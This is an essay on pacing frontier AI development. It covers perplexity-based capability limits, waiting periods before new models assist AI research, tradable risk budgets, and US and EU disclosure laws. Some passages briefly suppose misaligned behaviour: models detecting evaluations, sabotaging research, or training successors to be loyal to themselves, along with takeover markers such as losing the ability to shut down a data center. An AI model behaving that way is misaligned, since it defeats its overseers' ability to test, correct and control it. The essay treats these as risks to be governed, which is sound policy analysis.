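A shared limit needs a measure that different companies can apply. Pachocki suggested a measure of pre-training in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from this stage, and that later training and prompting draw them out. OpenAI has tracked pre-training for years with a single number, log-perplexity, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text kept out of its training data.

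To calculate it, one looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next and takes the negative logarithm. A probability of 1 gives an error of zero, and smaller probabilities give larger errors. Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the errors are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30. Then

log-perplexity = (0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.83

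perplexity = e^0.83 ≈ 2.3

A perplexity of 2.3 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. Most of the error in this example comes from the last token, to which the model assigned a low probability. If it had given that token a probability of 0.2, log-perplexity would have fallen to 0.66.

OpenAI's published figures lie in the same range. The table converts them to perplexity. Pachocki does not name the base of the logarithms, so the conversion assumes natural logarithms, which are usual in machine learning. The third column, one divided by the perplexity, is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

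| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki connects with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation; the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning, which led to today's reasoning models |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
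| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 (expected) | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, so far unknown |

The average probability that models assigned to the correct token rose by only ten percentage points between GPT-3.5 and the model that began solving open problems. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which level.

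He takes that unpredictability as a reason to limit the score itself. The tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by the time of GPT-4, because newer models got nearly everything right, and no test exists for an ability that nobody has foreseen. Log-perplexity remains informative across generations. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations does not measure. For this reason, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus thinks log-perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute, though perhaps not exactly the right one, in comments Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

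Pachocki's sense of urgency comes from OpenAI's results in mathematics. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and solutions began arriving one after another. He thinks pre-training research could change just as suddenly, perhaps as early as 2027, because people in that field have often overlooked simple ideas for years. AI would then rapidly improve the process that produces better AI. Pachocki expects AI to speed up work on alignment and monitoring too, but probably not enough to keep up.

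Mathematics is an imperfect guide to AI research, because a proof needs no equipment, while researchers have to run a new training method to test it. Pachocki acknowledges that his field relies more on experiments. He also attributes OpenAI's steep progress in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The avalanche he fears is a forecast about AI research based on mathematics, and OpenAI's own record shows at most its beginnings.

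The first limit would be based on log-perplexity combined with other measurements and would stay in force until developers reached the agreed milestone in monitoring. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a system checks the reasoning a model writes out before it acts for signs of misconduct. He expects current methods for auditing alignment to degrade further as models improve, partly because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Once developers reached the milestone, they could continue to a second limit with its own milestone.

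The dilemma between A and B makes it important to set the milestone in advance. Otherwise, either company could declare its monitoring adequate whenever it wanted to resume, and its rival could not tell whether that judgment was honest.

A developer can forecast log-perplexity before starting a run, which gives it a practical advantage over most capability tests, although the forecast doesn't show what the model will be able to do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that the measure is good for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training and published Anthropic's own curve in reply, but he sees three drawbacks to basing limits on it.

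### Four weaknesses Pachocki concedes

Companies test their models on different texts and train them on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI's figures measure how well its models predict the company's internal code, which outsiders do not have. Scores also depend on how a company splits text into tokens. If one company's software splits the same text into 5% fewer tokens, the same total error is spread over fewer tokens, so a score of 0.76 becomes 0.80 even though the model predicts the text equally well. That increase is two thirds of the distance between 0.76 and the upper end of the window where Pachocki expects new abilities.

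Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible when companies cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, split into tokens the same way, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called this access a special case. He suggested that companies might instead report bits per byte, which divides the total error by the length of the text and so does not depend on how the text is split, though they would still need to use the same text. Mowshowitz also questions OpenAI's own series, which may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

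Pachocki also concedes that log-perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, whereas a cybersecurity test at least shows whether a model can break into a computer. A limit of 0.70 would rest on the belief that something important happens near that score, though nobody can yet say what it is. Pachocki sees this uncertainty as part of the argument for stopping there, but a legislator might find the number awkward to justify to the public.

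Log-perplexity also doesn't capture progress made after pre-training. Letting a model reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without changing its log-perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's curve hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning. A limit on log-perplexity alone would have restrained very little of that progress. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover it, but he does not list them.

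The last weakness is that log-perplexity has an unknown floor above zero, because no model can predict text perfectly. If the floor is 0.60, a model at 0.76 has 0.16 of avoidable error, and improving to 0.70 removes three eighths of it. If the floor is 0.40, the same improvement removes only a sixth. Pachocki expects scores to improve more slowly near the floor, and each small improvement to bring a larger increase in intelligence. Successive limits would therefore have to be set closer and closer together, by an unknown amount.

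These concessions weaken the case for a single fixed number more than the case for publishing scores. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and to build limits around in many kinds of pacing. A company that sees its rival's perplexity fall sharply learns that the rival is moving fast, even if it can't tell exactly how large the gap between them is.

### Limits relative to people

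Altman and Brockman's essay of November 30 gives two principles for common standards, one of which is that there should be evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. They write that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This reason goes further than Pachocki's, because a limit based on human understanding could remain in force even when monitoring was good enough to lift the limit in Pachocki's proposal. It would rise as people gained confidence in safety techniques or became more capable themselves.

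The other principle is that a developer should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman want the test to focus on whether people can monitor the model. They favour perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the measure for both principles. Perplexity suits the thresholds better than the limits set relative to human ability, because a score compares one model with another and they do not explain how to convert it into a distance from human ability.

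Neither proposal has yet set a level for the first limit, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no date either. If the purpose is to stop before the window of 0.68 to 0.70, and the model at 0.76 already exists, the first limit would have to fall between 0.70 and 0.76. Differences in how the companies split text into tokens could alone shift a score by most of that gap, so they would have to agree on a common test before they could agree on a number.

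Altman and Brockman also name no enforcer or penalty. In the two-developer game, an agreement without a penalty works only if companies can recognise a breach, discover it early, and punish it by returning to the race. It is fairly clear whether a score has fallen below a limit, but not whether safeguards are "sufficient", and Altman and Brockman accept that applying the standards will take some judgment. If every company judges its own safeguards, the least careful one determines how fast the rest move.

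Leaving these questions open is defensible. The companies have to trust each other's numbers before they can negotiate a limit, and Microsoft and Anthropic both published scores within two weeks of Pachocki's essay. Altman has suggested that the companies take up perplexity under the White House accord, in which they agreed to develop safety standards. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products may also conflict with antitrust law, which is a reason for a public authority to take part. So far, though, no company has agreed to stop at a particular score, and publishing one does not commit it to do so.

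### Keeping new models out of AI research

METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. A waiting period would limit this use of AI by barring a company, for a fixed time, from using a new model to develop a better one. The company could still sell or study the new model during that time.

The effect of a mandatory wait depends on how quickly models succeed each other. If each model builds the next, and nobody may put a new model to work until the wait is over, each generation takes the length of the wait plus the time needed to build a model.

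| Waiting period | Time per generation if building takes 10 days | Time per generation if building takes 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 24 days (2.4 times as long) | 314 days (1.05 times) |
| 60 days | 70 days (7 times) | 360 days (1.2 times) |
| 90 days | 100 days (10 times) | 390 days (1.3 times) |
| Nine months, about 270 days | 280 days (28 times) | 570 days (1.9 times) |

The same rule would thus barely slow an industry that is advancing slowly, but almost halt one that is advancing explosively. Real delays would be shorter than the table indicates, because older models and human researchers keep working during the wait. AI help currently about doubles Anthropic's pace, so a complete ban on that help would cut the pace roughly in half, and withholding only the newest model would slow it less.

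The AI Futures Project proposes the longest wait in the table, as an alternative to its compute floors. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. According to the group's own modelling, this rule would allow faster progress than the floors at low levels of capability and slower progress at high levels, where the group wants more of the delay.

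The group gives three further reasons for the rule. A model capable of sabotaging research, or of training its successor to serve its own goals, would get the chance to do so later. The public would probably get to use each model before the company used it for research, whereas now a company can keep its most capable models internal while outsiders know little about them. And people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to object to the rule, since they would expect it to slow very little.

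The nine-month rule does not stop capability from rising, because companies could meet it while continuing to train better models. The AI Futures Project also mentions a stricter version, which would bar every model above a fixed capability level from AI research for as long as that limit remained in force. It thinks a single country could adopt this version only if the level were fairly high.

Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days is much shorter. According to Mynavi News, the responsible agency could extend the period, and human researchers would use the time to examine the new model. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from the technology. A waiting period fits that view because it would keep AI systems from improving themselves in a rapid, unsupervised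 sequence but would not limit how capable any company's models may become. The wait is one of five principles he proposes for legislation.

Anthropic is voluntarily testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable. It may still use the model for security and safety research once it has found the model safe to run internally. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short one keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the minimum he wants the law to require of everyone. One would expect this gap if being cautious alone put a company at a disadvantage, although a company testing a new procedure might start small anyway.

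A rule that limits capability research has to separate it from safety research, and the two overlap. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself in the 14-day trial. The AI Futures Project would have auditors look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Ideally, the project would exempt testing, monitoring and safety work, but it would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Another option it offers is to let new models assist only with safety research that the company publishes.

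Amodei's version applies only to models much more capable than their predecessors, so it also needs to define how large an increase triggers the wait, and somebody has to measure capability before the wait can begin. Otherwise, a company could release its improvements in steps too small to count.

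## The case for a joint limit on total risk

Compute floors and waiting periods slow every developer, including one that has made its models safe. The AI Futures Project regards the pace of AI progress as an imperfect proxy for the real goal of avoiding an irreversible catastrophe. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model rather than to people, slowing research would probably help, but withdrawing the model until the company finds a remedy would be better.

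A limit on assessed risk gives the company a reason to do that. It also gives companies a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones that are ten times less efficient, because everyone who adopts them gets a lower risk estimate. Under such a limit, a company may move quickly when it has a strong safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

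Limits on each developer's risk do not determine how much risk the public faces, because the public is exposed to all developers at once. An aggregate target limits the total risk, and what each company may do is then derived from that limit.

### Estimating risk in advance

The AI Futures Project's best guess at the ideal regime is a risk limit, the last of its four options. The government would require outside risk assessors and give each one employee-level access to the frontier companies. Each assessor would estimate the risk from a company's operations over a specific future period, because nobody can correct the rule after an irreversible failure. The company's official risk would be a weighted average of these estimates, with the same weights for every company, and would have to stay under a ceiling.

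The group illustrates this with invented risk estimates. In its example, the 18 months from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development goes at full speed. The regime cuts that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group says that, with three frontier companies, this means an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month. The monthly maximum would be higher because the early months are probably safer than the later ones.

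The project admits that a 1% chance of permanently disempowering humanity is an enormous risk to permit. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread over the hours of a month, a 1% risk is about 14,000 times that rate.

According to a footnote to the 1% figure, an AI takeover would probably happen in steps, so the assessors need to agree on which step marks it. A late marker, such as a billion deaths, might come long after governments had lost the power to intervene. The project prefers early markers, such as the point at which a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data center, but expects these to be vaguer and harder to agree on. Until the assessors agree, an average of their estimates could mix the probabilities of quite different events.

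### A budget for three companies, then four

The project does not show how it got from 40% to 1%, but the calculation is short. If each company has the same monthly risk and the companies' risks are independent, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − monthly risk)^(companies × months)

Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. At a risk of 0.94% per company-month, the total risk is 40%, which matches the project's rounded figure. The table shows the total risk under different assumptions.

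| Companies | Months | Monthly risk of each | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 2.53% | 75% |
| 3 | 18 | 0.94% | 40% |
| 4 | 18 | 0.94% | 49% |
| 4 | 18 | 0.71% | 40% |
| 3 | 30 | 0.94% | 57% |
| 3 | 30 | 0.57% | 40% |

When a fourth company enters the market and obeys the same ceiling as the others, the total risk rises from 40% to 49%. To hold the total at 40%, the government has to lower every company's average risk to 0.71%. The three older companies must then cut their risk by a quarter because a new competitor entered.

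A longer period raises the total risk, just as a new entrant does. A year's delay, which is about as much as the project thinks the American lead over China allows, would extend the 18 months to 30. At 0.94% a month, the total would then be 57%. A monthly ceiling therefore limits how fast risk accumulates, but it keeps the total low only if the dangerous period is short or the companies keep getting safer.

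The nine-point estimate assumes, for convenience, that the companies' risks are independent. A fourth company adds less than that to the total risk if the companies' models share the same flaws, and more if its arrival makes the other three hurry. In either case, a rule such as "less than 1% per company" sets a target for total risk only if somebody has the authority to revise the 1% as companies enter and leave the field.

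### Who gets how much

Dividing the total equally is simplest, but companies start from different positions. For example, three hypothetical companies might have monthly risks at full speed that add up to 7.6%, while the joint limit is 2.82% a month, or 0.94% each if divided equally.

| Company | Risk at full speed | Equal shares | Shares by past risk | Shares by customers served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
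| X (20% of customers) | 4.0% | 0.94% | 1.48% | 0.56% |
| Y (30%) | 2.4% | 0.94% | 0.89% | 0.85% |
| Z (50%) | 1.2% | 0.94% | 0.45% | 1.41% |

If the total limit is divided equally, X must cut its risk by more than three quarters and Z by about a fifth. If it is divided in proportion to past risk, every company must cut by the same percentage, so Z, the most careful company, gets the strictest limit. Companies that expected such a rule would have a reason to look dangerous beforehand. Dividing the limit by customers served favours companies that provide a lot of service at little risk. In this example, Z would not have to cut its risk at all, and X would have to cut its risk by 86%.

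Emissions regulators have used versions of the last two methods. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes how regulators either give a company allowances for a fraction of its historical emissions or calculate its allowances by multiplying its output by a benchmark for efficient production. Under the benchmark method, a company that produces more receives more allowances, so the total can grow unless the regulator scales back every company's allotment.

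Whatever the shares, each company would prefer that the others cut their risk. If one of three companies doubles its monthly risk from 0.94% to 1.88%, the total rises to 49%, just as it does when a fourth company joins. The company keeps the revenue it earns by moving faster, while everyone bears the additional risk. Economists call this free-riding. Governments are tempted to do it too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that countries may regulate too little in order to outcompete their rivals.

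Naval powers had to agree on shares in 1922, when the Washington Naval Treaty limited each country's total tonnage of capital ships, the largest warships. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares this and other agreements with a possible AI treaty. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, which roughly matched the strength of their existing fleets. Japan had wanted 70% of the American figure. It accepted 60%, at least for a while, because the United States and Britain made a concession on a separate issue, agreeing not to fortify most of their Pacific bases further.

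The treaty stopped the race in battleships, but it set no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers, and the navies competed in those instead. Japan came to see its lower share as an insult and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. When Germany rearmed, the older powers did not cut their own tonnage to offset the new ships. Britain agreed in 1935 that Germany could build up to 35% of British tonnage, which added to the world's total.

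These difficulties arose over ships, which anyone can count and weigh. Shares of risk would be harder to negotiate because the parties would also argue about how much risk each was already causing. But a limit on total risk would have no equivalent of the cruiser gap, provided assessors noticed every important source of risk.

### Letting companies trade

If companies may trade their shares of the limit, the regulator does not need to know which company can reduce risk most cheaply. Suppose Z can remove another 0.1 percentage points of monthly risk for $10 million, while the same reduction would cost X $50 million. Z makes the cut and sells X the right to the 0.1 points for $30 million. Each company is $20 million better off than if X had made the cut itself, and total risk is the same.

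A model by Bornstein and Bedi shows what trade does to the argument about shares. A company chooses how many operations to run, weighing better performance against the cost of each operation. If *a* is the ordinary cost of an operation, *b* the price of an allowance for it, and *k* a number that describes how quickly performance improves with computation, the best choice is

operations = [k ÷ (a + b)]^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

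With k = 1 and a = 0.01, a company runs 10 units of computation when allowances are free and 5 when they cost 0.03. This amount changes with the price of allowances but not with the company's own allotment, which does not appear in the formula. At a price of 0.03, a company that received 8 units sells 3 and one that received 2 buys 3, so the initial shares affect who pays whom, but both companies run 5.

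The result depends on allowances having a price. When the European Union launched its carbon market in 2005, it issued too many permits, their price crashed, and critics declared the market a failure. Regulators then tightened the cap. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the emissions it covers have since fallen by roughly 47%. The EU had time to correct its mistake and could measure emissions at the smokestack, but AI regulators might not notice that a risk budget was too generous until the catastrophe it was supposed to prevent had happened.

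Another problem with trade among three or four companies is that a rich one could buy allowances to keep them from a rival. This would not change total risk, but one company might end up far ahead of the others. Carbon markets mostly avoid this problem because they have thousands of participants.

Nobody appears to have worked out a market in risk itself, but Christoph's proposal comes close. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits for it. Independent evaluators would set a risk multiplier for each developer. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, a developer with a multiplier of 0.5 would need permits for 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while one with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 2 would need permits for 2 × 10^26, so safety work would save a company money. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system, and permit auctions could pay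 for auditors in countries that have none.

The multipliers would connect the total to danger. If evaluators mistakenly set them all at half the correct value, developers could do twice as much training under the same cap. Christoph warns that compute is not the same as harm and that companies may split up their runs to stay below the threshold. But he thinks bank regulators have dealt with similar problems, since they require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets.

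Other proposals would use tradable allowances for different purposes. Bornstein and Bedi would cap only the electricity used to serve customers, and would give the allowances away so that companies do not move abroad. They want to lower emissions and increase competition, and they deliberately exclude training from the cap, so their system would do little about dangerous new models.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, countries cap their production of computing hardware and robots, then sell permits "to the highest bidder" (quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, 2026). Companies can resell the permits, and citizens receive the revenue as a dividend. The cap still allows production to quadruple every year. The auction divides permits within a country, but countries still have to agree on how to split the total. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely sympathetic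 review, sees no obvious way for the United States and China to split the robot cap. Equal limits per person would reduce China's lead, and the United States would object to limits based on what each country already has.

### A limit or a price

A government could also tax companies on the risk they cause and let them decide how much to reduce it. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the standard analysis of the choice between a tax and a limit. If the regulator knew every company's costs of reducing risk, either could achieve the same result. When those costs are uncertain, a tax still sets what companies pay for each unit of risk, but they will reduce risk less than the regulator expected if reductions turn out to be expensive. A limit guarantees the reduction, but the regulator can't be sure how much it will cost.

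Weitzman measured the expected advantage of a price over a limit as

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of one more unit of reduction. C″ is how quickly that cost rises with each further unit. B″, a negative number, is how quickly the benefit of a further unit falls. If C″ is 1 and B″ is −3, Δ equals −σ², and a limit is better. If B″ is −0.5, Δ is 0.25σ², and a price is better. So a limit is preferable when the benefit of a further unit falls faster than its cost rises. Weitzman's extreme example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight might bring too few planes, with disastrous results, or more than anyone can use.

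This is the formal version of Felipe Calero's argument for capping research compute where harm might arrive all at once. It suits compute or capability if danger jumps beyond some level. It suits risk less well, because reducing the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 39% is worth about as much as reducing it from 10% to 9%. The benefit is then almost a straight line and B″ is near zero, so by the formula, a tax on assessed risk is better than a limit. Newell and Pizer reached a similar result for greenhouse gases in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, where a price brought several times the expected net benefit of a quantity limit.

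Weitzman's formula leaves out practical matters, though, and at least one that he mentions favours a limit. A price works poorly when a regulator can cheaply tell whether a producer has passed a test but cannot measure the exact amount. Assessors might well agree that a company's risk is above 1% a month but disagree about whether it is 2% or 4%, which would change the tax bill. A tax high enough to reflect the possible loss of humanity's future would also bankrupt any company that owed much of it.

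If producers' costs are unrelated, a price does better relative to a limit as the number of producers grows, because a single price shifts the work to whoever can do it at the lowest cost. With C″ at 1 and B″ at −3, a limit is better for one or two companies, the two are equally good for three, and a price is better for four or more. Frontier developers use similar methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together, which reduces the advantage of a price.

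The legal economists Kaplow and Shavell object that Weitzman's case for limits assumes a fixed tax rate. They argue that taxes are better if the state can vary the rate with the harm or adjust it after discovering an error. Their argument is convincing for pollution that lasts decades, but a government might not revise a tax in time if the whole dangerous period lasts 18 months.

Trading keeps the total fixed while companies sort out who makes the cuts, so it seems to combine the merits of both instruments. But *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed shares can be better than tradable ones when the things being traded are not perfect substitutes. Units of compute are poor substitutes for one another, which was Calero's objection to tradable permits. Units of takeover risk would be much closer to interchangeable, so if anyone learns to measure that risk, there is a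 reason to trade it instead of compute.

### Slowing down late

The AI Futures Project favors risk limits over compute floors mainly because floors add most of their delay early, and the group would rather have it late. Gan's model suggests that a risk ceiling would delay development later. Gan limits each company to about a 1.6% chance of catastrophe per month, a ceiling chosen so that obeying it takes exactly one extra year. At full speed, the companies stay below that ceiling for the first 13 months, so all of the delay comes afterwards. Without a ceiling, one month at the level of risk reached at the end would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe. The ceiling limits the monthly chance for all three companies together to 4.8%.

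A risk ceiling fixes the risk but leaves the schedule uncertain, while a compute floor does the reverse. Gan compares this tradeoff with Weitzman's choice. In the model, the most capable system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows without safety research, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times. If every chip were used for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of 17 months, which fits within the 30 available. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep both the ceiling and the one-year limit on delay.

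Gan's most cautious plan therefore puts the delay at the start. Companies spend a year on nothing but safety research, then follow the original development path a year late, with all spare compute still going to safety. They can keep both promises as long as research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, and at that level the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers would get no service for 30 months. The project prefers late delay, but this plan delays early because companies need the safety knowledge before they build dangerous models.

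Slowing down also doesn't reduce the risk from models already in use. If that risk alone exceeds the ceiling, a company can comply only by making those models safer or withdrawing them.

### What its authors concede

The scheme depends on assessors who can credibly estimate the risk of an unprecedented event. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's existing assessment of the companies contains no quantitative risk estimates. Forecasters' estimates differ widely. Gan cites a group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, three companies would average 0.53% a month without regulation, and a 1% ceiling would affect them only in the riskiest months, if at all.

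Averaging does not remove the problem. Suppose three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%. The average is 1.23%, and the company must cut back. If it persuades only the most worried assessor to lower the estimate to 2.2%, the average falls to 0.97% and the company may continue. The project expects companies to apply this kind of pressure and doubts that an institution can easily withstand it. A badly run system might also take the place of rules that are harder to game.

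Governments could also abuse a limit on total risk. Compute limits apply to all frontier companies equally, so an administration can hardly use them to punish one it dislikes. If a bribed official overlooks forbidden computation, others can still find a fairly clear violation. But risk estimates depend on an assessor's judgment, and nobody can prove that the judgment was biased. Using the same weights for every company gives some protection, but not if the government chooses the assessors.

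Even honest estimates would miss some things. A company may keep its risk low this month but neglect research that would produce results only in several years. If rivals can easily steal or imitate its models, the early delay that floors produce may be worth more than late delay, since there is less to steal. For these reasons, and because competent assessors take time to find and train, the project would start with a simple pause or limits on compute use and introduce risk ceilings later.

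## The case for audits and reports that grow with risk

A limit on total risk works only if somebody can estimate that risk, and nobody has yet shown that they can estimate it reliably. Advocates of a tiered regime would start by collecting the evidence needed to do so. Developers near the frontier would publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the largest would also admit outside auditors. A regulator could stop a model only once there was reason to think it was dangerous.

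### Learning before limiting

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, explains why Anthropic campaigned for disclosure laws before asking for stricter ones. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but did not know how the danger would first appear or how to test for it. A detailed law written then might have imposed useless duties and missed the main risks. Disclosure would let researchers and the public see problems as they emerged, and legislators could later write narrow rules against them. By June 2026 Amodei considered the risks clear enough to justify binding rules, mainly because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding security flaws.

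*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) made a similar case for companies' own safety plans. Research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so Karnofsky wanted companies to adopt rough commitments early and revise them often, much as they release and improve software. He suggested that critics judge a plan less by how rigorous it looks than by how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves its open questions.

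Some legislators have built this kind of learning into their laws. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a new state office to report every year, starting in 2028, on the incidents it has reviewed and to recommend changes to the law. Illinois will require a similar report starting in 2029.

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence arrives in time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next generation of models is dangerous. Dangerous models would cost society 100 units if nothing stopped them, so having no rule costs 20 units on average. A cap imposed now would prevent the harm but cost 10 units in lost benefits, whether or not the models were dangerous. A reporting regime costs 1 unit and reveals the danger with probability d, in time for the government to impose the cap after all. Then

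expected cost of reporting first = 1 + 0.2 × [10d + 100 × (1 − d)]

If reports reveal the danger 80% of the time, this comes to 6.6 units, which is better than an immediate cap. If they reveal it less than 61% of the time, the cap is better. If the chance of danger is 50% instead of 20%, reports have to reveal it more than 91% of the time to be worth waiting for. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about the value of information can still disagree about caps. Someone who thinks disaster is likely, or who expects companies to miss or hide the signs of it, has good reason to prefer an immediate cap.

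### What the existing rules require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, roughly a risk of serious harm on a European scale. A developer may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

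These duties began in August 2025 for new models. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A Code of Practice, which companies may choose to sign, describes one way to meet the duties and sets deadlines for incident reports, where the Act only requires them "without undue delay".

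California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027. All three start at 10^26 FLOP of training compute and add duties for developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. New York had planned to define large developers by their compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the state switched to California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

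California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* puts California's maximum penalty at $1 million. Illinois's penalties match New York's, according to a summary by the government technology supplier Carahsoft.

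Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX voluntarily signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models during training and use, a company team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by January 31.

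| Regime | Who is covered | Main duties | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Models above 10^25 FLOP, with exceptions in both directions | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
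| California, SB 53 | Models above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | None | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
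| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus registration and a fee; framework from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, an oversight team and a board committee | None | Auditor to be hired by December 31, 2026 | None |

Summaries of the Illinois bill differ on when developers must start reporting incidents. Carahsoft gives January 2027, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives January 2028. The earlier date is probably correct, because the bill's text applies the 2028 date to frameworks and audits but not to incident reports.

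The state laws address catastrophic risk, which New York and Illinois define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

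In New York, any developer above 10^26 FLOP must publish basic facts about each new model, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical incidents. A developer that also has more than $500 million in revenue must write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and normally send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The law's penalties apply only to these large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face the $1 million penalty.

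Only Illinois requires a yearly audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

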